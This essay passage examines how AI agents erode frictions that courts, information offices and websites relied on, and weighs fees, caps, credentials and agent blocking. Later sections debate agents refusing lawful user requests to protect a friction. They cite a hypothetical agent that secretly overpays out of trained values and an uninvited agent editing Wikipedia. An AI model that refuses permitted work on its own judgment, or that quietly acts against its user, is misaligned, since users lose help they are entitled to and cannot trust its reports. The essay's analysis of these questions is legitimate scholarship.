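The other 5,000 are now worse off than before AI. Their right used to be too expensive for them to use, but a union or a legal aid lawyer might still have used it for them, and an employer had to allow for that. The new minimum removes the right entirely. It replaces a practical limit, the expense of claiming, with a legal one, much as publishers replaced the labour of copying with software locks. Voters can at least see the minimum in the statute book and object to it. A judge who quietly becomes stricter about evidence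 is harder to challenge, and the stricter standard also applies to people who never used AI.

One reply is that many of the new claims will be good ones. Arbel himself stresses that cost has kept many people from bringing claims. He cites a study estimating that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved each year, more than the roughly 100 million cases that state courts handle, though he warns that such estimates are unreliable. A common dispute costs between $2,754 and $6,370 in lawyers' fees. Many people also never consider a claim because they don't realise that a misfortune is a legal wrong for which someone else may be responsible, and a chatbot can tell them this.

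Cost is also a poor test of merit, because it can deter a strong claim for a small sum but not a weak claim for a large one. If suing costs $2,000, a worker with a 90% chance of recovering $800 can expect $720 and won't sue, while someone with a 10% chance of winning $50,000 can expect $5,000 and will. If suing cost less, the worker could sue, but so could people with a 5% chance of winning $10,000 and people who want to harass someone. Arbel expects more good claims and more bad ones, and doesn't think anyone can predict the balance.

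The federal data partly support the reply. If the difficulty of suing had mainly held back weak cases, the average case should have become noticeably worse once suing got easier. Shah and Levy found little sign of that among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Dismissals went from about 60% of these cases to 63%, settlements from 20% to 23%, and outright losses from 19% to 13%, while outright wins stayed below 1%. The number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, so several hundred more people each quarter are probably getting something. A settlement doesn't prove that a claim was valid, though, because a defendant may pay a weak claimant to avoid a larger legal bill.

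These results are compatible with Cohen-Sasson's. Only a minority of the complaints were flagged as AI-written, and he compared them with others from the same years in only two fields of law, so the flagged complaints could do worse without changing the overall figures much. Some AI-assisted litigants succeed. In December 2025 a father without a lawyer, who had used ChatGPT along with advice from friends and court clerks, won a custody dispute that had reached the US Supreme Court (Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026)).

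Most of the increase in self-represented plaintiffs came from people without a fee waiver, which courts grant to those who can't afford to file. According to Cohen-Sasson, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, though the number with one still rose by roughly 30% because the total grew so much.

So the new cases look about as mixed in merit as the old ones. That weakens the argument for shutting them out, but there is still no more time to hear them, and a valid claim delays the people behind it as much as a bad one does.

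### Equal arms or an arms race

Companies had lawyers and document software long before most individuals had anything comparable. AI agents could narrow this gap by letting a tenant answer a landlord's lawyer page for page, or they could only lead both sides to write more. A simple model of a contest suggests that both can happen.

Suppose a tenant and a landlord are fighting over $10,000, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the pages filed. Each side keeps adding pages until another page would cost more than it adds to that side's expected winnings. If a page costs both sides the same, each spends $2,500, a quarter of the amount in dispute, no matter how little a page costs.

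| Who has AI | Cost per page, tenant | Cost per page, landlord | Pages the judge receives | Tenant's chance | Each side spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $50 | $50 | 100 | 50% | $2,500 |
| Landlord only | $50 | $5 | 182 | 9% | $826 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | 1,000 | 50% | $2,500 |

When the landlord already has AI, giving it to the tenant too raises the tenant's chance of winning from 9% to 50%, which is much fairer. But compared with when neither side had AI, their chances are the same, neither has saved any money, and the judge has ten times as much to read.

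The model overstates the race to file more text because it leaves out the merits of the case. Both sides have less reason to pad their filings if the judge looks past the padding, and a page limit caps the length. The race should therefore be worst where overworked officials judge filings by their length, or where a party can win by exhausting the other.

Equality matters most when one side would otherwise not respond. Georgetown Law points out that a few companies bring most of the predatory debt cases in American state courts and aim to win by default when debtors don't respond. An agent can prevent a default by filing even a short answer. If enough debtors answered, companies might drop their weakest cases, and the courts would have less to do. In federal court, though, AI seems so far to have helped people start cases more than defend them.

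Shah and Levy consider an arms race one possible future, and point to the growth in docket entries on both sides of the profession. That growth is weak evidence that a race has begun. Entries rose by 23% even in cases where neither side represented itself, so those lawyers can't have been responding to amateurs with chatbots. Easier drafting would make everyone write more even if no one was responding to an opponent.

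They also worry about lopsided lawsuits that favor the individual. Many of the growing categories, such as civil rights and benefit appeals, involve suits against federal agencies. A plaintiff can now produce a motion in minutes, while the agency's lawyers may still need days to answer it and can't ignore it just because it looks machine-made.

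## What can replace a friction that has gone

An agency that needs days to answer a motion someone wrote in minutes will be tempted to make filing difficult again. It should first ask what purpose the old difficulty served, because a substitute that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

If friction rationed something scarce, such as driving tests, the office can use a lottery or a price instead to choose among people who all qualify. If friction sorted applicants by need, the office has to find better information about them, because a lottery ignores need. If effort signalled interest, the reader needs another signal that senders can't give to everyone, such as one of a limited number of applications. If friction slowed a decision, the replacement has to be a delay that the person deciding experiences. A seven-day wait may suit a loan, but it wouldn't help an overloaded complaints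 office, which would get the same complaints a week later.

### Quick measures and slow ones

Governments had responded in 56% of the 84 possible floods that Schmitz and colleagues collected, usually with a small or non-binding measure, such as guidance on using AI. They introduced AI tools in 25% of the cases, added friction in 17% and redesigned the service in 15%. None of the redesigns changed a service fundamentally. South Korea's online civil courts, for example, added a service for checking that a case number is genuine.

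According to Schmitz and colleagues, fees, caps and similar measures have worked in earlier surges and are quick to introduce, but they deter poor people and people who struggle with computers more than they deter others. Hiring, redesign and automation avoid much of that harm but take longer, so an office that hasn't prepared may have no option but to add friction when a surge arrives.

The table compares the main options. The timings are rough and assume that no court or legislature blocks or delays an option, except where noted.

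| Substitute | Whom it shuts out | How soon | Will better agents defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | People with little money or small claims | Weeks, if the office can already take payments | No, somebody still has to pay |
| Refundable deposit | People who can't spare the cash for a while | Weeks, plus time to agree rules for refunds | No |
| Cap per person | People with many genuine requests | Weeks, if the office knows who is asking | Yes, unless it checks identity |
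| Identity check | People without documents or with reason to stay anonymous | Weeks where a digital identity system exists, years elsewhere | Partly, since people can lend their identity |
| Attendance in person | Disabled people, carers, people who live far away | Weeks, if there are offices and staff | No, though people can hire stand-ins |
| Blocking agents | People who can't manage the process alone | Days | Probably, as agents come to look like ordinary users |
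| Narrower entitlement | People just outside the new limit | Months or years, usually through legislation | No |
| Redesigned or automatic service | People whose records are wrong or whose case is unusual | Months for a form, years for a whole system | No, there is less work left to delegate |
| AI on the receiving side | People whose cases the software misreads | Months for a single step | Depends on whose AI improves faster |

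### Australia's fee for information requests

An Australian fee for freedom of information requests never took effect, although Schmitz and colleagues include it among the responses that appear effective.

The government introduced the bill in September 2025. It would have allowed fees for requests and for reviews of refusals, except from people seeking their own personal information, who made 74% of requests in 2024–25. Regulations would have set the amount, with mandatory waivers for financial hardship. According to the Senate committee report in the Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, the government wanted a fee broadly in line with those of the states and territories, nearly all of which already charge between $30 and $57.65.

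The government argued that AI bots, criminals and foreign actors threatened the freedom of information system. An official from the Attorney-General's Department told the committee that some agencies were getting requests written with AI, often long and hard to understand. But InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) reported that departments could not produce evidence that bots, criminals or foreign actors were misusing the system. Bots may still have been making requests, since agencies don't have to record whether a request came from one.

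Requests to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, rose by 2,288% in 2023–24, the most striking surge in the committee's report. The surge did not require AI agents. Most of the requests came through a single website, and the regulator blamed a campaign to divert its resources. A $50 fee would probably have stopped most of the requests.

The fee would also have stopped others. The Australian Lawyers Alliance told the inquiry that hostile governments and big companies could easily pay $50, whereas a small news outlet might need to make tens or hundreds of requests a year. A hundred requests would cost it $5,000. A waiver would help some people, but they would have to fill in another form to apply for it.

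The bill also proposed to let agencies refuse any request that would take more than 40 hours to process. This would limit the size of a request, which a $50 fee doesn't do. But processing time also depends on the agency, so one with poor records could refuse requests that a well-organised agency would answer.

The lower house passed the bill in November 2025, but the government lacked the votes in the Senate and withdrew it on 5 March 2026. The Parliament of Australia's official record, *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025), now lists the bill as "Not Proceeding". The finance minister, Katy Gallagher, promised to bring reforms back, but there is no sign of a new bill yet. In October, The Point's *‘Financial coercion’* reported a push by crossbench politicians to stop the government from using legal costs to deter requests.

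### Why a fee stops a campaign but not a claim

Like the cost of suing, a fee deters requests that are worth little to the sender, whatever their merit.

Suppose an office receives requests from four kinds of sender:

| Sender | Number of requests | Value of each to the sender | Fee of $1 | Fee of $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest campaign | 2,000 | $0.50 | stops | stops |
| Freelance reporter | 40 | $30 | sends | stops |
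| Company studying a rival's contracts | 5 | $2,000 | sends | sends |
| Person with a 2% chance of winning $50,000 | 1 | $1,000 | sends | sends |

A $1 fee would stop the campaign, which would have to pay $2,000 for something worth $1,000 to it. Raising the fee to $50 would drive away the reporter, but not the company or the person with the long shot. To deter the long shot, the office would have to charge more than $1,000, which would also deter nearly every honest claim for a modest sum. Several people who gave evidence in Australia wanted only a nominal fee, aimed at automated and vexatious requests. This example supports them if the flood comes from bulk senders, but a nominal fee will hardly reduce a flood from thousands of people with one valuable claim each.

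A refundable deposit is better for the reporter. If the office returns $50 for every request made in good faith, her 40 requests cost her nothing in the end, although she needs $2,000 up front if she sends them all at once. A deposit still doesn't deter the long-shot claim. Even if the office refunds only successful claims, a 2% chance of success makes the expected cost $49, far below the $1,000 the claim is worth. The office also shouldn't keep forfeited deposits, because it would then gain by calling requests frivolous.

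The same arithmetic applies when sending a message takes computing time instead of money. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer solve a small puzzle tied to each email before sending it. The puzzle takes some work to solve but very little to check. If each puzzle takes ten seconds, someone who sends 30 emails a day uses five minutes of computer time and probably won't notice. A spammer who wants to send a million a day needs about 116 computers running constantly.

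An intelligent agent has no special advantage in solving the puzzle, which requires calculation rather than judgment, but faster hardware does help. If a spammer's chips are 100 times as fast as an ordinary phone, a puzzle that takes the spammer ten seconds will take the phone nearly 17 minutes. Ten seconds of computing also would not deter someone appealing the refusal of a $500 insurance claim.

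### Friction by design

Computational postage is an early example of a wider habit among engineers that *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) describes. A system that looks wasteful for its basic task may be solving a second problem, such as fairness or trust. The stock exchange IEX sends every order through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 millionths of a second. A person wouldn't notice the delay, but it matters a great deal to high-frequency traders, whose profits can depend on being slightly faster than everyone else. They complained that the exchange was being unfair.

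The coil is better targeted than most of the frictions that agents remove, because it burdens only people who compete on tiny differences in speed. It also works against software. A booking site could do something similar by collecting requests for a minute and then ignoring the order in which they arrived, much like the batch lottery for visa appointments.

*Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023) argues that the law should require some designed friction online. Examples include a delay before a social media post appears, a notice that prompts people to think, and a question that tests whether users understand what they are agreeing to. In the United States, such rules must comply with the constitutional protection of free speech. Frischmann and Benesch compare them to bans on using megaphones at night, which courts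 judge less strictly than censorship as long as the bans apply regardless of what the speaker says.

Agents can weaken comprehension questions, notices and delays. An agent can answer a question correctly while its user understands nothing, and it can dismiss a notice its user never sees. A delay fails in the same way as the seven-day wait for a loan, unless something brings the post back to the user's attention.

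### Counting people without naming them

A cap on requests per person stops bulk senders directly, without charging anyone. If each person may have three open requests, a campaign needs 667 people to send 2,000 at once. But a cap per account does little if an agent can open more accounts, so the office has to know whether two requests come from the same person.

More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, and Schmitz and colleagues recommend connecting it to the services most at risk. The same system can fill in facts the government already holds, which makes applying easier for people who qualify. But it also gives the office the person's name, which the office may not need. Australia's bill would have ended anonymous information requests, and some witnesses objected that people sometimes have good reason not to identify themselves. A public servant who suspects wrongdoing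 in her own department might not ask for the documents under her name.

Personhood credentials are a proposed way to enforce a cap without collecting names. They would work roughly as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and gives them one that they store on their phone.
2. When the person uses a website, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one.
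3. The website receives a code that stays the same each time that person returns but is different on every other website.

The site can therefore count one person's requests without learning who they are, and two sites can't match their records by comparing codes.

Most of the privacy risk arises when credentials are issued. To prevent people from getting two, the issuer has to keep a record of everyone who has one, perhaps from passports or eye scans, and that record can leak. A badly designed system might also let an issuer and a website work out together who made a request. Once showing a credential takes one tap, sites that don't need to know whether a visitor is a unique person may start asking for one. People without documents would then lose access to many services.

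A credential also doesn't show that a person did the work. Users can let their own agents present it, which is fine for a cap because the aim is to limit the number of requests per person. The weak point is that people can rent out credentials they aren't using. If 667 people each lent theirs for $5, the protest campaign could get its 2,000 requests through for about $3,335. The cap would then become a price of about $1.67 a request, which may still be enough to stop the campaign.

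Requiring people to appear in person is harder to get round, but it shuts out those who can't easily travel. Crowded offices can also lead deserving applicants to give up, as happened after closures of American disability offices. In-person visits also use up the staff time they are supposed to save. If 4,500 people a week each need 15 minutes at a counter, that takes 1,125 staff hours, or about 30 full-time workers. One visit to confirm a person's identity, good for several years, would take much less time than a visit for every request.

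### May a website turn away a user's agent?

A site can block agents only if it can recognise them. Blocking otherwise looks simpler than the other options, because a site can start within days and doesn't have to charge people or ask who they are.

Srinivasan (2026) explains in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement* that the usual methods of controlling bots are weak. A site can publish a file called robots.txt asking bots to keep out, but obeying it is voluntary. Browsers and bots send a short label that identifies them, but any bot can send the label of an ordinary browser. AI can now solve many of the picture puzzles meant to keep bots out.

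Srinivasan proposes instead that agents carry signed identification. The company that runs an agent signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public register. A site could then admit signed agents on conditions, such as one visit an hour, instead of banning them all. It could also charge per request. At a tenth of a cent each, an agent that checked a booking page every minute would cost its user $1.44 a day, while a reseller running 10,000 of them would pay $14,400 a day.

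However, signatures identify an agent only if its operator chooses to use them, and an unsigned agent can still pose as a person using a browser. Srinivasan also warns that if sites admit only agents approved by a few identity providers, those providers could become a cartel that keeps small developers off the web.

Amazon has gone to court to keep an agent out of its store. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI out of the store. Comet did not send the label that would have let Amazon detect and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

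The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The case depended on whether the user or Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity had probably not broken either law. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping the assistant get in.

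The ruling doesn't give agents a right of access. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, and it said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The ruling also doesn't stop Amazon from blocking agents it can detect.

The reasoning may not cover every agent either. An OpenAI Dot has its own computer in the cloud, which its provider owns or rents. If that computer contacts the store directly, it does something Perplexity's servers did not do. The court limited its decision to the facts before it and declined to say what would happen if Perplexity had more control over the assistant.

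Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

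A public office needs a better reason to block agents than a shop does, because someone whose agent can't use a benefits website has nowhere else to apply, while a shopper whose agent can't use Amazon can go to another store. Washington State lets officials refuse information requests that they believe a bot generated, according to the Australian committee's report. Such a rule could stop a campaign of automated requests, but it could also exclude a blind man whose agent filled in a single form for him.

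### Changing the service itself

If a government can't control how many people apply, it can reduce what they stand to gain by paying less, tightening the conditions or penalising failed applications. An agent can't get round a smaller benefit, but the cut affects everyone who depends on the benefit, including people who never used an agent. Tighter conditions may not reduce the office's workload either, because people who narrowly miss them can still apply and staff have to refuse them.

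The Netherlands took a narrower approach. Companies there had been filing objections to official home valuations on owners' behalf and collecting fees. A reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain types of request, but homeowners kept the right to object. This removes the profit from bulk filing, but it doesn't limit objections that a homeowner's own AI agent writes for free.

An office can redesign its process to reduce the work in each request. A complaint form can ask for a date, an amount and a single document instead of leaving a large empty box that encourages a 40-page letter. People whose problems don't fit the form will still need another way to explain them. An office can go further and remove the application altogether. For example, the shop with the price guarantee could pay the difference whenever a price fell, since it knows what every customer paid.

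In the Australian evidence, several agencies also supported letting people get their own records without using the information law. Since 74% of requests are for personal information, this could take most requests out of the system without charging a fee or turning anyone away. Someone would still have to check the records, and the Department of Home Affairs reads an average of about 175 pages for each request of this kind.

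Automatic service will cost more wherever the budget relied on people not claiming. Large redesigns are also slow, because several agencies have to agree and the law often has to change.

The remaining option is for the office to use AI too. Governments in the study by Schmitz and colleagues mostly used it for one step of the process, such as spotting fake medical certificates in Brazil or summarising the mood of comments on British planning proposals. Software that sorts letters and finds the relevant page can help with long submissions, which fees and caps on numbers do not address. Letting AI decide cases would save much more time, but many countries restrict automated decisions by government, and people it wrongly refuses may struggle to find out why. Tools for detecting fakes will also need constant updating, because the people making fakes have the same models.

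### An office with five times its usual complaints

The office in the backlog example can decide 1,000 complaints a week and normally receives 900. It now receives 4,500. If nothing changes, its backlog will reach 182,000 within a year.

It reads a sample and finds three groups of complaints. Agents for 300 people have each sent the same complaint six times, which accounts for 1,500 repeats. Another 1,200 complaints come from customers of one energy company, each overcharged $30 by the same billing error. The other 1,800 are separate complaints, half of them about less than $50. For simplicity, suppose all the complaints except the repeats are justified.

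A $50 fee would solve the office's problem almost immediately. Nobody would pay it to repeat a complaint or to recover less than $50, so only 900 complaints would be left. But the energy company would keep $36,000 a week that belongs to its customers, and another 900 people a week would give up good complaints.

The office can do better by dealing with repeat complaints first. Complainants already give their account number with the company, so the office can accept only one open complaint per account about each matter, without asking for a passport or a credential. This limit takes a few days to set up and leaves 3,000 complaints.

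Next it can investigate the billing error once and order the company to repay every affected customer, including those who never complained. Suppose this takes as much work each week as 50 ordinary complaints. Suppose also that a shorter form and software to sort the documents then cut the time for each of the other 1,800 complaints by 30%, though these changes may take months to introduce.

| After this step | Complaints a week | Work, measured in ordinary complaints |
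|---|---|---|
| No change | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| One open complaint per account and matter | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| One investigation of the billing error | 1,800 | 1,850 |
| Shorter form and sorting software | 1,800 | 1,310 |

The office is still about 310 a week over its limit, so it needs more staff or fewer disputes. It could get both by charging companies instead of the people who complain about them, much as landlords fund England's Housing Ombudsman. If a company had to pay $200 for each complaint it lost, it would have good reason to settle a $40 complaint early. If companies settled a quarter of the 1,800 complaints before the office opened them, the work would fall to 995, just within the limit, and charges on the rest could pay for more caseworkers. The office should charge only when the company loses. Otherwise an agent could offer to withdraw a worthless complaint for $150, and the company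 would save money by paying.

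## Should an agent preserve a friction its user wants removed?

An overloaded office may need months to redesign its service. Until then, its workload depends partly on what companies such as Meta and OpenAI let their agents do for people. An agent could refuse to send 500 requests to one office, and a self-driving car could refuse to move one space along the kerb, even where both acts are legal.

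Few people would want an agent to leave its user struggling with a form that serves no purpose. The dispute is about relied-upon friction.

### The argument for holding back

The case for preserving such a friction runs as follows:

1. The rule has a legitimate purpose.
2. It achieves that purpose only because using it to the full is a nuisance.
3. If many people hand the nuisance to agents, the rule stops working.
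4. Whoever makes an agent sets one policy for millions of users.
5. The maker should therefore consider what happens if all those users make the same request, and refuse it if the total harm outweighs the total benefit.

The fourth step matters because a single user's request often does no harm. Suppose a street has 20 two-hour parking spaces and gets 60 visitors spread evenly over an eight-hour day, each staying two hours. The visitors need 15 of the spaces. Some people who work nearby own cars that re-park themselves every two hours, as one Tesla did in Janesville.

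| Self-moving cars there all day | Spaces left for visitors | Visitors who find no space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |

Each of the first five drivers can truthfully say that their car inconveniences nobody. A carmaker whose software parks all ten cars can't.

*Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, by the legal scholars McKenna and Hartzog (2026), distinguishes two ways the amount of an activity can matter. When "scale is more", each act does a little harm and the harms add up. When "scale is different", a new kind of effect appears once there is enough of the activity. For example, a few delivery robots on a pavement are annoying, but a large number could change the character of a walkable neighbourhood. The parking example probably belongs in the second group, because five cars don't cause a smaller version of the problem that ten cause.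 Refund claims mostly belong in the first, since each one costs the shop roughly the amount of the refund.

McKenna and Hartzog write for lawmakers and judges, who can miss a harm when they look at one act at a time. A company can make the same mistake if it tests its agent on one user's request at a time.

Scale also makes a wrong refusal worse. McKenna and Hartzog discuss Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that an employer who rejects people for an arbitrary reason does limited damage, because other employers don't share that reason. If they all use the same hiring software, the same people are rejected everywhere. Likewise, an agent's maker who thinks that a form ought to be hard can affect millions of people, while a clerk who thinks so affects only the people at one counter.

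People may also adapt once a practice becomes common. A restaurant has little reason to ask for deposits while hardly anyone books spare tables, but it would soon start if agents booked them every night. A company that stops its agent from booking spare tables may only delay the deposits that would have solved the problem.

### Doubts about each step

People often disagree about what a rule is for. A council may limit parking to help shops, while residents support the limit because it keeps commuters away. The disagreement is deeper over freedom of information laws. A journalist may say that the laws exist to let the public see what the government is doing, and that an office with too many requests needs more staff. An official may reply that the law never promised more openness than the office could handle. A developer that limited its agent's requests to protect the office would be taking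 the official's side.

Even when the purpose is clear, the friction may be accidental or unjust. In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) grades activities from 0 (automatic) to 6 (physically impossible), with level 1 for what is legal and easy and level 2 for what is possible but annoying. He thinks current AI mostly moves activities from level 2 to level 1 or even 0, and presumes this is good because paperwork and phone calls waste time and leave worthwhile things undone.

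Mowshowitz's exceptions include activities that impose costs on other people, act as signals, or could be exploited on a large scale by ruthless people. These exceptions partly support the argument for preserving friction, but they are broad. His list of arrangements that rely on friction includes free samples, credit cards with a 0% introductory rate, and discounts for customers who bother to look for them. An agent's user has no obvious duty to protect any of these, and Mowshowitz thinks losing some such arrangements will be good.

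He also prefers frictions that transfer something, such as fees, to those that only waste time. By that standard, an agent's refusal is a poor way to protect a rule, because the user either wastes the time anyway or gives up.

Mowshowitz does give the other side an answer to the common objection that anything people may do the hard way must also be acceptable when it is easy. He thinks it is reasonable to tolerate some activities only as long as they are annoying enough. His main example is American sports betting. He would let people bet at physical venues, but he thinks it was a mistake to let heavily advertised phone apps make betting effortless. If he is right, the legality of re-parking doesn't settle whether a carmaker should automate it.

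The third step of the argument is vulnerable because one company's refusal may achieve little. Suppose ten workers want their cars to re-park themselves on the street described in the table. If a carmaker that supplies five of the cars refuses, all 60 visitors still find a space. If it supplies only two, 12 visitors find no space, compared with 20 if it had not refused. And if those two drivers switch to a rival's software, the refusal helps no one. Refusal should therefore work better for cars, which people replace every few years, than for browser agents, which they can replace in minutes.

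A refusal might still affect habits. Mowshowitz thinks that when a harmful act gets easier, people respond slowly at first and then quickly, and that their new habits are hard to change. An early refusal could slow that process, though the effect would be hard to measure.

The last two steps raise the question of authority. Voters can remove a council that sets bad parking rules, but they can't remove a carmaker. The carmaker's refusal would also apply in towns that don't mind re-parking. As McKenna and Hartzog note, copyright law sometimes holds the supplier of a tool liable because rights holders can't pursue everyone who copies with it. But copyright law defines what the supplier must prevent, whereas a company that protects an unwritten rule decides this for itself.

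A carmaker could reply that it needs no authority to leave out a feature, and few people would say it enforces parking policy by selling a car that can't re-park itself. This reply is less convincing for a general-purpose agent, which a company sells as able to do nearly anything a person can do online. If such an agent will write any letter except a certain kind of complaint, the exception looks much more like a rule than a missing feature.

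### What loyalty requires

The clearest form of the user's side of the argument comes from agency law, the branch of common law about people who act on behalf of others. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that a human agent must follow the lawful instructions of the principal, the person who gives them, and act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. The agent may not help the other side in a transaction or make a private profit from it.

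AI agents don't automatically meet this standard. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine someone who asks an agent to buy a phonograph for less than $450. The agent pays $350, although another shop sells an identical one for $300, because the more expensive shop has committed itself to ending animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values in the agent's training. The user never learns that they could have saved $50. Desai and Riedl consider this disloyal even though the cause is good. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, concluded that developers should train agents to be loyal to their users except when an act would break the law.

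An agent that refuses a lawful request in order to protect a parking scheme resembles the agent that overpaid for the phonograph. Both leave their users worse off for the sake of someone else's idea of the public good.

The case for loyalty is especially strong for people who could never afford help before. Rich people have long paid assistants to wait on hold and lawyers to write their complaints. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) argues that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now provide mainly to the wealthy. If agents refuse this work, a nurse still has to wait on hold while a banker has a secretary do it. A defender of the friction can answer that a rule may still work when a hundred people have secretaries but fail when a hundred thousand have agents. That is a good reason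 to change the rule, but it doesn't explain why only people who can't afford a secretary should face the friction.

An agent that refuses to remove a friction also puts its user at a disadvantage to people with less scrupulous agents. Suppose three people want the same cancelled appointment. Two have agents that check the booking page every minute, and the third has one that checks only once an hour to avoid burdening the website. The third person will rarely get the appointment. The maker of that person's agent will then lose customers and may soon make the agent check more often.

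However, agency law does not settle everything in the user's favour. Human agents can turn a job down, and by the definition Riedl and Desai quote, the relationship begins only when the agent agrees to act. Software can't agree to anything in this sense, but its maker can decide which jobs it will do. Much of the wrong in the phonograph case is the secrecy. If a carmaker says openly that its cars won't re-park themselves, drivers can move them by hand or buy another make. An agent would be disloyal if it promised to look constantly for an appointment and then checked once a day without telling its user. Kolt notes that human agents have a duty to pass on facts their principals would want to know, so a maker that wants its agents to hold back ought to say so in advance.

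Kolt also thinks single-minded loyalty is the wrong aim for AI agents. An agent that perfectly serves one person may still harm everyone else, so he wants agents to promote a wider range of interests. He points out that agency law has rules for agents who serve several people, such as a trustee who must treat all beneficiaries fairly. The comparison is limited, because a trust gives its beneficiaries a claim on the trustee, while other drivers on a street have no such claim on somebody's parking software. Agency law protects outsiders by requiring the agent to obey the law and deal honestly with them, but it does not make them additional principals.

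Pattison and colleagues come closer than Kolt to a pure loyalty view. They argue that people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent because an agent, much like a web browser, is only another means of doing what they may already do. This argument fits a benefit claim, which is worth the same no matter who fills in the form. It fits less well when the rules don't limit how much each person can take. If each information request takes an hour to write, hardly anyone sends 500, so an agent changes how many requests people send as well as how they send them.

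They do say that makers can confine agents to tasks that their users would themselves be "able and entitled" to perform. The word "able" could be an important limit, because nobody is able to check a booking page every minute for 17 hours, even though anyone is entitled to look at it. A limit based on what a determined person could do by hand would let a nurse have as much help as a banker gets from a secretary, but not as much as a hundred secretaries could give.

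### Letter and purpose

If an agent's duty to obey the law extended to the purpose behind a rule, loyalty to a driver would not excuse helping the driver defeat that purpose.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, argues that developers should design agents to refuse illegal acts even when breaking the law would benefit their users. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that serves their users, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid attention. The proposal gives priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, rather than demanding obedience to every law. It also lets agents take some legal risks. The article makes its strongest case for agents that do the work of government officials. Such a duty might not cover even an ordinary parking offence,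 and re-parking is often not an offence.

Agents could consider a rule's purpose if developers wanted them to. Older proposals for law-abiding software relied on programmers to translate a few rules into code, which would capture little beyond the rules' wording. A current model can read an ordinance alongside the council's explanation of it and recognise that a driver's plan obeys the ordinance but defeats its purpose.

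This doesn't mean the agent should refuse. *Law-Following AI* argues partly from the legitimacy of democratically enacted laws. Councillors voted for the words of the ordinance, not for a model's guess at their purpose. Drivers can also look up those words before they leave home, but have no way to check the model's guess in advance.

As a sensible compromise, an agent could give a rule's purpose as much weight as a court would. When the wording is unclear, judges often consider what the legislature wanted. A judge might decide that moving a car by one space does not end a "continuous period" of parking. An agent should warn its user of that risk, and could reasonably refuse if a court seemed likely to rule that way. Where the wording clearly allows the move, the duty to obey the law gives the agent no reason to refuse.

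The purpose of a law deserves more weight when an agent works for the state. A benefits office could have its agents send every notice on the last permitted day, in language few claimants understand, and still comply with the letter of the law. A driver may take advantage of a gap in the rules, but the office's job is to carry out the law, and claimants can't go to a different office.

### Rules written for agents

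Agents could avoid guessing at a friction's purpose by following rules published for them. The rules could come from the company that makes the agent or from the places where people use it.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. According to Desai and Riedl, who examined the February 2025 version, a model should first obey the company that runs the platform, then the developer who built the product, then the user, and finally any other guidelines in the document. A restaurant or parking authority has no place in that order, so its interests count only if an instruction or guideline protects them.

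Desai and Riedl are more concerned that the user ranks below two companies. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant for a shop called Acme answers a question about a competitor's product by offering to describe Acme's own. That is fine for a shop's assistant, but a personal shopping agent that followed similar hidden instructions would work against its user. Some companies already have a motive to give such instructions. According to Desai and Riedl, the AI shopping service Daydream receives a 20% commission.

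The same conflict of interest should make people wary when a company says its agent is preserving a friction for the common good. If Meta's Muse began to discourage returns because they burden small shops, the policy would also benefit the businesses that Meta plans to charge for sales. To earn trust in such a policy, a company would have to publish its reasons and let outsiders check that the policy also applied where it cost the company money.

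Pattison and colleagues would let websites decide most restrictions on agents, subject to conditions. A website would have to publish how it treats agents, and agents would have to identify themselves and show that a user had authorised them. If the user could have visited the site anonymously, the agent would not normally need to give a name. The site could restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk, and only if the restriction was likely to work, no milder one would do, and it did not do more harm than good. Fraud or overloaded servers could justify a restriction, but a wish to stop customers from leaving could not.

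In March 2026, an uninvited agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia's pages and writing new ones. Volunteers soon spotted it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues think the ban is compatible with their conditions, because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check new pages. Those volunteers know how much checking they can manage, which the maker of an agent can only guess.

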